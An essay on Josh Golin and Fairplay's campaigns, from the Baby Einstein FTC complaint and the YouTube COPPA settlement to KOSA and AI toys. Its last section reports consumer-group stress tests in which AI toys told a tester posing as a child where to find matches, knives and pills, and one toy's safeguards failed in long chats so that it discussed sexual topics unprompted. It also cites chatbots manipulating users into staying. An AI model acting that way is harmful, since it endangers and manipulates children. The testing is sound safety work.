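# Josh Golin: from the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood to Fairplay

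## Golin's early work and the campaign against advertising to children, 2000 to 2015

Josh Golin is the executive director of Fairplay, a US nonprofit that campaigns against marketing to children. He joined as an intern in 2003, when it was called the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood (CCFC), and took charge in 2015. The organisation became Fairplay in 2021. It now opposes the sale of AI toys and chatbots to children, for reasons similar to those CCFC gave for opposing television advertising and baby videos. CCFC held that young children cannot recognise what a company is doing to them, and that a company promising parents an educational benefit should have evidence for it. Golin worked on the campaigns that produced those arguments, under the psychologist Susan Linn.

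### How CCFC began

Linn founded CCFC in 2000 with Alvin Poussaint, a Harvard specialist in children's mental health and a civil rights activist, and a small group of academics and health professionals. Linn and Poussaint worked at the media center of the Judge Baker Children's Center, a Harvard-affiliated mental health institution in Boston, and had first wanted to make children's television. *Electric Youth*, Elton's February 2012 profile of Linn in Boston Magazine, describes the pilot they shot for a series about an ethnically diverse city soccer team. The pilot won awards, but a full series cost far more than they had. By their account, McDonald's offered to sponsor part of the show if the characters wore its shirts or one of them worked in its restaurant. A colleague suggested giving the characters a bracelet that the producers could also sell to viewers. Linn and Poussaint turned down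 both ideas and never made the series.

In 1998 the US public broadcaster PBS imported *Teletubbies*, a British programme for children as young as 12 months. Linn, a ventriloquist who had appeared on *Mister Rogers' Neighborhood*, wrote the next year that the show's educational claims were unfounded. CCFC was founded soon after. In her farewell letter, *Changes Ahead for CCFC and for Me*, Linn recalled that other groups already worked on food marketing, violence and sexualisation, and that she wanted one to tackle the commercialisation of childhood, which she believed linked these issues. The founders had no money and no staff. They first called the coalition Stop Commercial Exploitation of Children. An early press statement from the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood still included the old name in brackets, but the coalition had dropped it by March 2005.

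In September 2000 Linn organised a protest against the Golden Marble Awards, which were prizes for commercials aimed at children. A week later she appeared on Democracy Now!'s *Targeting Tots* with Paul Kurnit, president of an agency that had sponsored and judged the awards.

### Linn's argument and the advertisers' reply

Linn made her case in the book *Consuming Kids* (2004), in articles and in many interviews. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

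1. Young children cannot reliably tell advertising from programming, or see that an advertisement is trying to persuade them.
2. Marketers study how children think and build their appeals on what they learn.
3. The marketing contributes to real harms, among them obesity, family stress and the loss of creative play.
4. Parents cannot hold it off alone, because much of it works by going around them.

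Conclusion: marketing to young children exploits them, and governments should restrict it.

The opening premise involves two abilities, recognising an advertisement and understanding that it is meant to persuade. WBUR's *Protecting Kids From Marketing, Ads, And Commercialization* (2015) includes a Boston Globe paraphrase in which Linn held that children "cannot distinguish between advertising and programming". Dale Kunkel, a communication researcher at the University of Arizona, gave Elton a different finding, that children under eight cannot understand the persuasive intent of advertising. A six-year-old may well recognise a commercial and still take it as plain information about a toy. Kunkel's finding is therefore more useful to Linn, since it covers older children and holds even if a child can tell a show from an advertisement. But the argument weakens after the age of about eight, so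 CCFC needed other grounds for some of its campaigns. When it attacked the publisher Scholastic in 2011 over coal-industry teaching materials for fourth graders, who are nine or ten, Linn complained that the lessons left out coal's negative effects.

Harvard Magazine's *Toddling Consumers* (2005) quoted Linn as writing that setting the advertising of earlier decades beside that of the 2000s was "like comparing a BB gun to a smart bomb". She also pointed to the child psychologists who helped to refine the newer advertising. James McNeal, a pioneer of research on child consumers who later became critical of marketing to children, estimated that companies spent $50 billion a year on marketing to children up to 16.

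The claim that marketing harms children is the weakest part of the case. Linn usually called marketing "a factor" in the harms, and much of the research she could draw on found associations rather than causes. Elton acknowledged this difficulty with obesity, since children who watch a lot of television see many food advertisements but are also sitting still. Much of Linn's conclusion could stand without this premise, because if a child cannot recognise persuasion, aiming it at her is unfair even when the product is harmless.

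Advertisers answered that parents decide what to buy. Greg Livingston, co-author of a book on marketing to mothers and children, told Elton that companies have a right to make people of any age aware of their products and that the industry polices itself well. He said mothers like to hear what their children want because they lack the time and money to buy food or toys that go to waste. The Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood protested in its *Statement on the Rights of Children, Families, and Food Marketers* (2005) that Kraft, Kellogg's and General Mills had joined the advertising industry in a lobbying group, the Alliance for American Advertising, whose purpose was "to defend the right to advertise to children".

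In *Food Marketing to Children in the Context of a Marketing Maelstrom*, Linn called the food industry's advice that parents "just say no" simplistic at best and cynical at worst. She wrote that companies encourage children to nag, portray adults on screen as incompetent, mean or absent, and treat a parent's disapproval as a selling point. Her example was Kraft's Lunchables, a packaged children's meal that one marketing expert recommended partly because parents did not fully approve of it.

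Both sides could cite McNeal's other estimate, that children influence $1.2 trillion of their parents' spending each year. Livingston would see children giving their mothers useful information, and Linn would see pressure that companies had paid to create. The advertisers' reply is strong about who makes the purchase, since a four-year-old has no money, but weaker about the effect on the child, because it leaves parents to repeatedly undo, for every product, persuasion that the child could not judge.

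Sweden, Norway and Greece had banned or restricted advertising to children, but a general ban was not a realistic option in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive or unfair business practices, had tried to limit such advertising in the 1970s. After a backlash, Congress cut the agency's powers and restricted its funding. In 1998 Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which the FTC enforces and which requires online services to get parental consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. Data collection became a concern for CCFC later. Its best-known early case relied on the older and simpler rule that advertisers may not deceive.

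### Golin's first years at CCFC

Sources give few details of Golin's early career. According to Fairplay's *Staff* page, he started as an intern in 2003, has stayed ever since and succeeded Linn in 2015, but the page doesn't list the posts he held in between. Elton gave his title as associate director in 2012 without saying when he got it. *Man with a mission* (2019), a profile by the regulatory news service MLex, opens by remarking that he never planned to become an advocate. It is unclear what he had planned or why he took the internship.

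Three or four years after his internship, Golin was writing for both lawyers and parents. *Beyond Commercials* (Linn and Golin, 2006), published in the Loyola of Los Angeles Law Review, discussed how food marketers target children. It was the first article after the introduction in a symposium issue, *Food Marketing to Children and the Law* (2006). The other contributors considered whether industry self-regulation worked, whether consumer protection statutes gave grounds to sue, and how far the First Amendment protected advertisers. In January 2007, Golin published an article of his own, *Putting the Book Back in Book Fair*, in the parenting magazine Mothering.

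### The Baby Einstein case

Julie Aigner-Clark, a mother and former teacher, shot the first Baby Einstein video in her basement in late 1996 and sold the company to Disney in 2001 for $25 million. By 2005, Baby Einstein had annual sales of $200 million and about 90 percent of the market in videos for infants. The Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood (CCFC) cited those figures in its *Complaint and Request for Investigation*, which it filed with the FTC on 1 May 2006 against Baby Einstein and a smaller rival, Brainy Baby.

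CCFC disputed specific claims in Baby Einstein's marketing. On its website, the company promised that one video "fosters the development of your toddler's speech and language skills" and that another would help a baby understand what numbers mean. In a television commercial, a father said he could almost see his baby's mind expanding. CCFC also objected to the brand name and to customer testimonials under headings that credited the videos with teaching colours or lengthening attention spans. Under its policy, the FTC considers the "net impression" that all this material leaves on a reasonable consumer, so CCFC did not need to find one sentence that was flatly untrue.

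CCFC then argued that the companies lacked the reasonable basis an advertiser must have before making a factual claim. The companies' own statements supported this argument. A Baby Einstein representative had told the Chicago Tribune that the DVDs were "not research-based", and Brainy Baby's chief executive had acknowledged that no research supported videos as learning devices for babies. CCFC also argued that the claims were false, because television might harm children so young. It cited the American Academy of Pediatrics, which advised against any screen time before age two, and a study that associated each daily hour of television before age three with lower reading and memory test scores.

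The argument about missing evidence was much stronger than the charge of falsehood. It put the burden of proof on the companies, which had already said publicly that they could not meet it. The charge of falsehood required proof of harm, but the developmental psychologist Daniel Anderson, whom the complaint quoted from a newspaper article, had spoken only of "some weak evidence" that the videos might be harmful.

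CCFC also anticipated the defence that Baby Einstein sold the videos for parents and babies to enjoy together. It argued that the discs had a repeat function, which let them keep playing without an adult, and that the company's website displayed letters from parents who used the videos as a babysitter while they showered.

The FTC ended its inquiry into both companies on 5 December 2007 without taking enforcement action. *Staff Closing Letters*, its public list of ended inquiries, shows letters that day to the companies' lawyers and a reply to CCFC. Chief Marketer's *Disney Unveils New Baby Einstein Site After Complaints* reported that both companies agreed to modify their websites substantially and to make sure they could support any later educational claim.

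In its reply to CCFC, the FTC said that sellers of videos for children under two could not rely on general theories of child development or on studies of materially different products. Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood (2008) quoted this language the following July in urging the FTC to act against a third company, the cable channel BabyFirstTV, and make it refund subscribers. CCFC had won the rule it wanted, but the FTC had not found that the first two companies broke it. Linn thought corporations would conclude from the outcome that they could lie to parents until somebody caught them.

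She turned to private lawyers, who told Disney they intended to sue on behalf of parents who had bought the videos while the company was marketing them as educational. Disney settled on confidential terms, according to Elton, and in September 2009 offered refunds. *Disney offers refunds for Baby Einstein products* (University of Washington, 2009) puts the refund at $15.99 a disc, for up to four discs per household, on purchases between 5 June 2004 and 5 September 2009, though MediaPost has the period ending a day earlier. The university also presented the refund as a vindication of its own researchers, who it said had shown the videos to be "actually detrimental". In its 2008 letter, CCFC had described the same line of research more carefully, as showing an association between watching baby videos and slower language development.

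Linn found the refund offer on the Baby Einstein website, where it was hard to find and came with no explanation, and rang a New York Times reporter. The paper ran the story on its front page in late October and called the refund a "tacit admission" that the videos did not make infants cleverer. Disney denied this, and MediaPost quoted Susan McLain, Baby Einstein's general manager, calling the refund a "customer satisfaction action" and rejecting any "admission of guilt". The company accused Linn of a smear campaign. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is Baby Einstein so smart?* (2009) reproduced a statement in which the company also complained of "extreme positions that try to dictate what parents should do, say, and buy".

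The refund dates leave it unclear whether Disney was admitting that its past advertising was deceptive. Disney stopped making educational claims in 2007, but the refund also covered purchases made during almost two years after that, which fits its explanation of customer satisfaction better than an admission. However, companies do not usually reach confidential settlements with class-action lawyers as routine customer service. No court or regulator ever ruled on whether the advertising was deceptive.

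Disney's remark about dictating to parents was the advertisers' standard reply, but it suited this case badly because the Baby Einstein claims were aimed at adults. Parents need accurate information to decide well, so someone who rejected everything Linn believed about children and advertising could still have supported the complaint, and the refund did not test her larger argument.

In 2011 CCFC complained to the Federal Trade Commission again, about Your Baby Can Read, a kit that cost about $200, the National Law Review reported. This time the agency sued. The settlement included a ban on the product's name and a $185 million judgment. The agency agreed to suspend all but $500,000 of the judgment because the company was failing.

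Golin's part in the Baby Einstein case is hard to establish. He was on the staff throughout, but others took the known steps. The FTC addressed its reply to Linn and to Angela Campbell of Georgetown University's Institute for Public Representation, a legal clinic. Linn and another lawyer from the clinic signed the 2008 letter, and Linn found the lawyers for the threatened suit and called the Times. In Elton's account, Golin appears only when CCFC began to lose its home as a result of the victory.

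### The break with Judge Baker

Days after the Times story, Poussaint phoned Linn to say that Judge Baker's board was furious with them both. He later told Elton that Disney had apparently complained to the center more than once. He and Linn said the board asked them to stop giving interviews and to go easier on companies in their campaigns. They refused, and the board said it was reviewing CCFC's future. In the weeks that followed, Golin said, Judge Baker had to approve anything the group wanted to put on its website. The center also stopped CCFC from giving its annual award for the worst toy. In January 2010 it told Linn that it was closing the project and that the group had a month to leave.

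The Valley Advocate reported that CCFC called this payback for the Disney refunds. Judge Baker gave a different reason, writing to Elton that neither its purpose nor its staffing and facilities suited a project devoted to advocacy. Disney did not answer Elton's requests for an interview.

The timing favours CCFC's version. Judge Baker had housed the group for a decade, and the center's staff had boasted of the project to reporters and featured it in the annual report. Doubts about whether the group fit there surfaced within days of a front-page story that embarrassed Disney. But the evidence that Disney pressured the center comes from Poussaint, who hedged it, and nobody has shown that the company threatened the center or asked it to expel anyone. The board had many members from law and finance, who may have disliked public fights with large companies without any prompting. The center was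 about to honour Poussaint at a gala in March, but he refused the award and moved his office to Harvard Medical School.

Judge Baker owned CCFC's name, materials and contact list, so CCFC stood to lose all three when it was evicted. It needed the list to reach the supporters whose letters gave its campaigns much of their force. Golin and Linn negotiated a deal that let them take all three when they left in February 2010. Two days later they were working from offices provided by another nonprofit, Third Sector New England.

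### Linn hands over to Golin

The group recovered quickly. In the spring of 2011, Scholastic dropped the coal curriculum within days of CCFC's first protest. After more than 56,000 people wrote to the publisher, it said it would scale back corporate-sponsored teaching materials in general. Linn told Elton that the win showed CCFC had survived "what was potentially a fatal blow". CCFC was also devoting more of its work to screens themselves, apart from the advertising on them. When Barth (2012) interviewed Linn for *Commercial-Free Childhood*, CCFC had become the host of Screen-Free Week, an annual event in which families and schools give up entertainment media, and was helping to write a guide to technology for child care workers.

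In 2015 Linn announced that she would leave on 30 June. She wrote that she had taken CCFC as far as her "particular skills and attributes" allowed, and that she would go on speaking, writing and teaching about play. At the time, CCFC sent its alerts and newsletters to more than 55,000 people and had never accepted corporate funding. Golin, whom she called a "fantastically competent and committed colleague", became executive director on 1 July, twelve years after joining as an intern.

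## The move from advertising to Big Tech and the new name, 2015 to 2024

Golin took over an organisation that had made its name by challenging what companies said, most famously in the Baby Einstein case. Campaigners could object to a television commercial without objecting to the programme around it, but advertising is harder to separate from an online service. A child watches YouTube for free and advertisers pay for it, so its owner, Google, earns more the longer she watches. Google also earns more when it knows more about her, because behavioural advertising selects advertisements according to what a person has done online before. Autoplay, which starts the next video unprompted, is part of the same business, and rules about what advertisements may say would not stop it.

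Complaints about data and design also covered more children. Linn's argument was strongest for those under about eight. COPPA protects children up to 12 regardless of how well they understand advertising, and an objection to features that keep people scrolling can extend to teenagers. But adults also find it hard to stop scrolling, so the case for special rules for 16-year-olds requires evidence that these features harm them in particular. Evidence of harm was already the weakest part of Linn's argument.

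Golin's statements show that he first treated advertising as the harm itself and later as the motive for other harms. In Fairplay's *Advocates Say Google's YouTube Violates Federal Children's Privacy Law* (April 2018), he accused Google of "illegal data collection and advertising practices". Three years later, when Fairplay (2021) announced its new name, he criticized the internet's "business model of intrusive data collection and extended engagement". In the February 2023 testimony quoted in Fairplay's *Annual Report*, he listed compulsive overuse, cyberbullying, eating disorders and sexual exploitation, all harms that can occur without a child seeing an advertisement.

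### The YouTube complaint

CCFC's dispute with YouTube began on 7 April 2015, while Linn was still in charge, when it and seven other organisations, including the privacy group Center for Digital Democracy (CDD), asked the FTC to investigate YouTube Kids, Google's video app for young children. Their lawyers' letter, the Institute for Public Representation's *Request for Investigation into Google's Unfair and Deceptive Practices* (2015), invoked the general ban on unfair and deceptive marketing. Angela Campbell, who had also worked on the Baby Einstein complaint, later described the YouTube Kids filing as the start of the effort that ended in a settlement over YouTube itself.

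On 9 April 2018 CCFC, CDD and 21 other groups filed a complaint about the main YouTube site, this time under COPPA. Campbell's clinic at Georgetown drafted it. The law covers services aimed at children under 13 and services whose operators know they are collecting data from children that young. The groups said that Google collected children's locations, phone numbers and persistent identifiers without telling parents what it collected or getting their consent. Persistent identifiers are codes that let a company recognise the same user across different sites.

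Google argued in its defence that its terms of service limited YouTube to people aged 13 and over. A company representative told Spangler (2018), in *YouTube Illegally Tracks Data On Kids, Groups Claim In FTC Complaint*, that "YouTube is not for children" and offered YouTube Kids as the alternative. The coalition therefore had to show that Google knew children were using YouTube. Its members, among them the Consumer Federation of America (2018), cited a study in which 80 percent of American children aged 6 to 12 used YouTube daily. They pointed to channels such as ChuChuTV Nursery Rhymes & Kids Songs, which had 15.9 million subscribers, and to a "Parenting and Family" package of popular channels that Google sold to advertisers at a premium. In the complaint, whose headings Snopes (2018) reproduced, the groups also argued that senior YouTube staff had publicly acknowledged the children's content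 and that a nominal age limit did not excuse the company.

On 4 September 2019 the Federal Trade Commission and the New York attorney general announced that Google and YouTube would pay $170 million, with $136 million going to the FTC and $34 million to New York. The FTC's share was the largest it had ever obtained under COPPA. As in the Baby Einstein case, some of the best evidence came from the company's own statements. Google had told Mattel, the maker of Barbie, that YouTube led the top television channels in reaching children aged 6 to 11, and had told Hasbro that YouTube drew more regular visits from children than any other website. Yet it had told one advertising company that YouTube had no users under 13 and that its channels did not need to comply with COPPA.

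The FTC alleged that particular YouTube channels, including those of toy companies, were children's sites, not that YouTube as a whole was. It also alleged that YouTube knew this because some channel owners had told it so and its staff had picked videos from those channels for YouTube Kids. The remedy required YouTube to build a system for channel owners to mark their videos as made for children, notify the owners that COPPA might apply to them, train its own staff every year, and obey COPPA from then on. On the same day, YouTube announced that it would limit data collection on children's videos and turn off comments on them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Pay $170 Million for YouTube Child Privacy Breaches* (2019).

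The settlement's weak point was that it relied on channel owners to label children's content, even though they shared the revenue from targeted advertisements and would lose money by applying the label. The commissioners approved the settlement three to two, and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, one of the dissenters, focused on this problem. In her *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter* (2019), she called the settlement "impressive as far as it goes" but doubted that it would bring all the children's content on YouTube into compliance. She wanted a "technological backstop" (quoted in EPIC's *FTC YouTube Settlement Fails to Safeguard Children's Privacy*, 2019) to catch content that the channel owners did not label.

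Golin was proud of the settlement but also unhappy with it. In Common Dreams' *Advocates Blast 'Paltry' $170 Million Penalty for Google's Violations of Child Privacy* (2019), he welcomed "considerably less behavioral advertising" to children but called it "extremely disappointing" that the FTC had not required more substantive changes or done more to hold Google to account. CCFC and its allies had said in 2018 that penalties could reach billions of dollars. Golin was more cheerful when addressing supporters in *This will seriously limit creepy kid-targeted ads*, where he called the reduction in tracking "a direct result of CCFC's advocacy", though he also called the settlement "far from perfect". The FTC gave some support to his claim about CCFC's role when it thanked the coalition for "valuable information".

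Google chose to comply by collecting less data and dropping personalised advertisements on videos marked as made for children, so it did not have to ask parents for consent. Fairplay and CDD later asked the FTC to investigate whether Google had kept that promise. According to Privacy International's *NGOs call on FTC to investigate Google and YouTube*, they alleged that personalised advertisements were still running on such videos and sought penalties of tens of billions of dollars.

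### Facebook, Amazon and an Instagram for children

A month after the YouTube settlement, Golin spoke at an FTC workshop where a YouTube vice president also spoke. His entry in the FTC's *Speaker Bios* (2019) mentions COPPA complaints against YouTube, the Google Play Store, Facebook and Amazon. The results of these complaints varied widely.

In October 2018, with the support of 18 other groups, CCFC filed its complaint about Messenger Kids, Facebook's messaging app for children. It said the app collected personal information from children as young as five without valid parental consent. In February 2019, CCFC joined Common Sense Media and 15 other groups in asking the FTC to look into game purchases children had made without permission, which Facebook employees had called "friendly fraud". When the FTC settled a broader privacy case with Facebook that year, CCFC complained in a statement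 that the settlement sold children out.

The Amazon complaint went better, though it took four years. In 2019 CCFC and CDD complained to the FTC about the Echo Dot Kids, a children's version of Amazon's smart speaker with the Alexa voice assistant. They said that when parents asked Amazon to delete recordings of their children, the company kept written transcripts and went on using them. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay a $25 million civil penalty and delete the data. The settlement also barred it from training its algorithms on that data.

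By June 2021 Golin's organisation was also campaigning against Facebook's plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13. The product had not been released and so had broken no privacy law, which meant the campaign had to rely on public pressure. Facebook paused the project that September. By then Frances Haugen, a former employee, had leaked documents that drew attention to Instagram's effects on teenagers, so it is hard to say how much the campaign contributed. Campbell, who chaired Fairplay's board at the time, later called Haugen's disclosures a turning point in what parents understood about social media.

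### A new name and a design code

CCFC became Fairplay on 23 June 2021. Campbell explained that its advocacy had changed to match marketers' digital techniques while "our name hasn't". The old name described a childhood without commerce, which no longer covered complaints about autoplay or location tracking. Golin said the organisation would still confront individual companies but that it was time to demand "more systemic solutions". His experience with the FTC explains this demand, because each complaint dealt with one company's past conduct and took a year or more to produce anything, during which the company could release other products.

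Golin's systemic solution was a design code, a set of rules for any online service that children are likely to use. Fairplay's model was the UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, due to take effect that September, which makes the best interests of the child a primary consideration in design and prohibits uses of children's data that harm their wellbeing. Such a code applies before anyone complains. A company also cannot avoid it by declaring that its service is for people over 13 when children plainly use it, which removes the question that dominated the YouTube case.

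Fairplay sought new laws and FTC rules. Next TV's *CCFC Re-brands As Big Tech-Targeted 'Fairplay'* noted that the agency had traditionally enforced rules more than it wrote them. Allies in the campaign included the American Academy of Pediatrics, Common Sense and RAINN, which works against sexual violence. In 2022 Fairplay, CDD and 19 other groups asked the FTC to ban manipulative design, Fairplay's term for features such as endless scroll that keep children using a service or push them to spend money or share data. California passed its own design code in September 2022, which required the most private settings as the default for children. A federal judge blocked the law a year later on First Amendment grounds, after the technology trade group NetChoice sued.

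The Oak Foundation paid for the design code campaign from its programme against child sexual abuse. Fairplay takes no money from technology companies or any other corporation, according to TSNE, the nonprofit that gave CCFC offices in 2010. In the year to June 2023, Fairplay received $1,997,399, about 64 percent of it from individual donors and the rest from grants. It spent $1,350,722, roughly half of that on campaigns. Golin and Campbell told supporters that their donations had helped triple the budget in a few years.

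The policy on corporate money protects Fairplay from the pressure that CCFC believed Disney had put on its former host. It still allows donations from fortunes made in technology, and that year's donors included the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder. Foundations also have their own priorities. When Fairplay announced the Oak grant, the first concern it listed was sexual exploitation, which has little to do with advertising, though the coalition may well have had that concern before it received the money. Golin discloses in *Josh Golin*, his speaker's biography for Children and Screens, that the Waltons Trust funds Fairplay's work for phone-free schools, including a small portion of his own time.

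### Golin before Congress

According to the same biography, Golin has appeared before Congress twice. The second time was in February 2023, at the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing on protecting children online, and Fairplay said it was his second year in a row of testifying. According to Fairplay's summary, he told senators that the algorithms choosing content for young users are designed to maximise profit "without any regard for children's wellbeing". He asked for a law that would extend privacy protections to more young people and make companies put children's wellbeing first in their design choices.

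Kristin Bride testified at the same hearing. Her son Carson died by suicide at 16 after other users bullied him through anonymous messaging apps. She and Fairplay later filed an FTC complaint against another such app, NGL. According to Fairplay's *Campaigns*, they objected, among other things, that NGL's marketing strongly suggested paying users could find out who had written to them, which the company had admitted it could not reveal. Like the Baby Einstein complaint, this one challenged a promise the seller could not support.

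Parents like Bride became central to Fairplay's lobbying. In late 2022 Fairplay and two other groups organised a letter to congressional leaders from 57 parents who blamed social media for their children's deaths. The groups also brought eleven mothers to Washington for two days of meetings. The parents wrote that they had been attentive and that no family could manage these risks alone. This was an effective answer to the advertisers' old argument that parents should just say no. The parents' stories are weaker evidence of how often a particular design feature causes such a death, because each also involves other people's conduct, such as a bully's or a drug dealer's.

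### The Kids Online Safety Act

The parents and Golin were asking for the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in 2022. Its main provision is a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) describes the duty as covering harms from design features like endless scroll and algorithmic recommendations. These harms include eating disorders, depression and anxiety. Liu's *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (2026) explains that platforms would also have to give minors protective settings by default, offer tools to parents and answer users who report harm. The bill covers social media, online games, messaging apps and video streaming.

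Civil liberties groups object mainly to the duty of care. A company could face legal action if its recommendations contributed to a teenager's depression, but it cannot reliably predict which posts will do that. The easiest solution is to show minors nothing on the subject, which would remove lawful posts by people who have recovered along with the harmful ones. The FTC would help to enforce the duty, so the party in power would influence which topics seemed risky. Fight for the Future (2026), a digital rights group that has organised opposition to the bill, warned that under a Trump FTC the result would be "a censorship and surveillance nightmare", especially for LGBTQ+ young people who rely on online communities. David Inserra of the libertarian Cato Institute made a similar argument without the partisan element, telling Liu that the bill would let the government define protected speech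 as dangerous to minors.

KOSA also faces a privacy objection, because a platform that owes special duties to minors has to work out which users are minors. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation accepted that the House of Representatives version does not explicitly require age checks, but predicted that companies would demand identity documents or face scans anyway to avoid liability, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). That would be awkward for Fairplay, which had spent years trying to reduce the data companies hold on children.

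Supporters reply that KOSA regulates products rather than speech. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Congress Has a Chance to Get Kids' Online Safety Right* (2026) says the bill concerns how platforms "design and operate their products". Fairplay has also argued that the present system is bad for the young people KOSA's critics want to protect. Its June 2023 report on LGBTQIA+ youth found that platform design exposed them to more risk than their peers, including from content that promotes eating disorders.

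The supporters' argument is strong for autoplay, endless scroll and default settings, which a company can change without looking at a single post. It is weaker for recommendations, because although an algorithm that chooses what to show next is a design feature, a company can hardly make it less likely to worsen an eating disorder without deciding which posts about food and bodies to hold back. Fairplay's research also doesn't resolve the worry about who will enforce the law. Senator Edward Markey shares that worry, and he can't be dismissed as an ally of the industry because he sponsors children's privacy legislation himself. Markey (2026) said that KOSA could be "weaponized against LGBTQ+ young people" and offered to keep working on it with the sponsors.

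The Senate passed KOSA by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but the bill died in the House over free speech concerns, according to Gizmodo's *Despite Critic's Warnings, Kids Online Safety Act Advances to Senate*. On 29 June 2026 the House voted 267 to 117 for the KIDS Act, a package that includes a version of KOSA without the duty of care. It calls for platforms to have "reasonable policies" against a list of harms such as threats of violence, sexual exploitation and drug sales. Most of these are already crimes, so the list is less of a threat to lawful speech, but it omits the depression and compulsive use that Golin had described to senators.

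The other dispute was over preemption, the overriding of state laws by a federal one. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had offered that June to support KOSA if Congress blocked state laws on AI. An earlier draft of the House package would have stopped states from passing stricter children's safety laws, but a late compromise let states pass them.

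That concession mattered to Fairplay, whose response to the House was noticeably kinder than that of Blackburn and Blumenthal, who wrote KOSA. *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026) called the package "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability". Fairplay (2026) called it "a valuable step forward" and said it would keep pushing for a duty of care.

On 5 August 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee approved the stronger version of KOSA by voice vote. The bill had 75 cosponsors, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. In Fairplay's *Statement on Senate Commerce Committee Approving KOSA* (2026), Golin said it would be the most important online safety law for children in almost three decades (since COPPA). He mainly credited the bereaved parents for getting it that far and asked both chambers to pass the strongest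 possible version before the end of the year. The bill still needed approval from the full Senate and an agreement with the House on the duty of care.

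## AI toys: from Hello Barbie to Amazon's removals

CCFC began campaigning against talking toys in 2015, seven years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its first target was Hello Barbie, which Mattel announced while Linn still led CCFC and put on sale that November, after Golin had taken over. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes how the doll worked. A child held down its belt buckle and spoke, and the doll sent the recording over Wi-Fi to remote servers, where software chose the most relevant reply from thousands of prewritten lines. The doll could also bring up something a child had told it weeks earlier. CCFC objected that companies were recording and analysing what children confided to a doll. Mattel eventually withdrew Hello Barbie after a backlash over privacy and hacking.

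Aristotle, which Mattel announced in January 2017, was a smart speaker and camera for a child's bedroom. Mattel meant it to serve the same child for years, soothing a crying baby and later helping with homework. CCFC, now led by Golin, petitioned the company not to release it. The group objected to the data Aristotle would collect and to the idea of a machine comforting a baby in a parent's place. Senator Markey and Representative Joe Barton also wrote to Mattel about privacy. In October, Mattel cancelled the product before it went on sale, saying that it did not fit the company's technology strategy. It is unclear how much the criticism influenced the decision.

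Fairplay repeated the privacy complaint in 2019, about Amazon's Echo Dot Kids, and both objections returned when companies began putting generative chatbots into toys. The new toys also raised a problem that Hello Barbie didn't have, because a chatbot composes each answer on the spot, whereas Mattel could read every line of the doll's script before a child heard it. A toy maker can only try to steer a chatbot with guardrails, which are filters and instructions meant to keep it away from certain subjects.

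### The 2025 advisory

On 20 November 2025 Fairplay published *AI Toys are NOT Safe for Kids*, an advisory urging families not to buy AI toys that holiday season. About 80 organisations and 80 experts signed it, according to Fairplay's *AI Toys Unsafe for Kids this Holiday Season, Advisory Warns* (2025). Rachel Franz, who directs the Young Children Thrive Offline programme at Fairplay, spoke for the organisation in the announcement instead of Golin, and often did so in the campaign that followed.

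The signatories included Linn; Sherry Turkle, an MIT professor who wrote *Alone Together*; and Jenny Radesky, a pediatrician who studies children's use of media. The list of experts also included a cloud computing engineer, a biotechnologist and members of Fairplay's board, so its length is weak evidence of scientific opinion.

The advisory gave five reasons to avoid the toys:

1. Most of them run on the same AI models as chatbots that have already harmed children.
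2. They exploit young children's trust by posing as friends.
3. They may disrupt how children learn to form relationships and handle conflict.
4. They collect sensitive data from children and their families.
5. They take time away from creative play and direct the play themselves.

The advisory's evidence is most direct on privacy, where it cites the companies' own policies and help pages. These show, for example, that the Miko 3 robot and the Loona robot dog can use facial recognition. The advisory also warns that toy makers may sell family data to brokers, but it does not claim that they do.

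The signatories mostly inferred their warning about relationships from general research on child development. They acknowledged that "we do not yet know" what happens when a child deeply trusts an AI toy while first learning to make friends. To support their claim that the toys make it hard to stop playing, they cited a Harvard Business School study in which companion chatbots often manipulated users into staying. The study didn't test toys or young children.

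The argument about play is older than AI. A child with an ordinary teddy bear has to invent the voice and the story, and the advisory cites a book by Linn on why such pretend play matters. It also repeats a saying among child development experts that the best toys are 90 percent child and 10 percent toy. The saying is a sensible rule of thumb, though nobody measured the percentages, and Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) used it a year later.

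The most striking statistic in the advisory is that 75 percent of children aged 3 to 10 believe Amazon's Alexa always tells the truth. It comes from an exploratory study that Stefania Druga and three colleagues published in 2017. Only 26 children took part, a detail the advisory omits, and they tried several devices besides Alexa. Children's understanding also changes enormously between the ages of 3 and 10. The study supports the claim that some young children trust a talking device completely, but it is far too small to support a percentage for children in general.

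### What the toy tests found

For what the toys actually tell children, the advisory relied on the US PIRG Education Fund (PIRG), the consumer group behind *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. PIRG's researchers bought four AI toys but could fully test only three, because a small robot called Robot MINI would not stay connected to the internet. The others were:

- Miko 3, a $199 robot on wheels for ages 5 to 10.
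- Grok, a $99 stuffed rocket from the company Curio for ages 3 to 12, unrelated to the AI model of the same name.
- Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from FoloToy, which gave no age range.

The researchers talked to the toys themselves, and set the user's age to five on Miko 3 and Grok for many of the questions. They asked about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence, first in brief exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. They also told the toys they wanted to leave, to see whether the toys would try to stop them.

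Grok refused to answer most questions about dangerous objects, though it suggested looking for plastic bags in a kitchen drawer. Miko 3 told the researchers where to find plastic bags and matches. Kumma did the same and also told them where to find knives and pills. In brief exchanges, all three toys tended to avoid questions about sex and drugs, but Kumma's safeguards failed in longer conversations. When a researcher mentioned kink, the bear, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, explained it in detail and then raised other explicit subjects unprompted.

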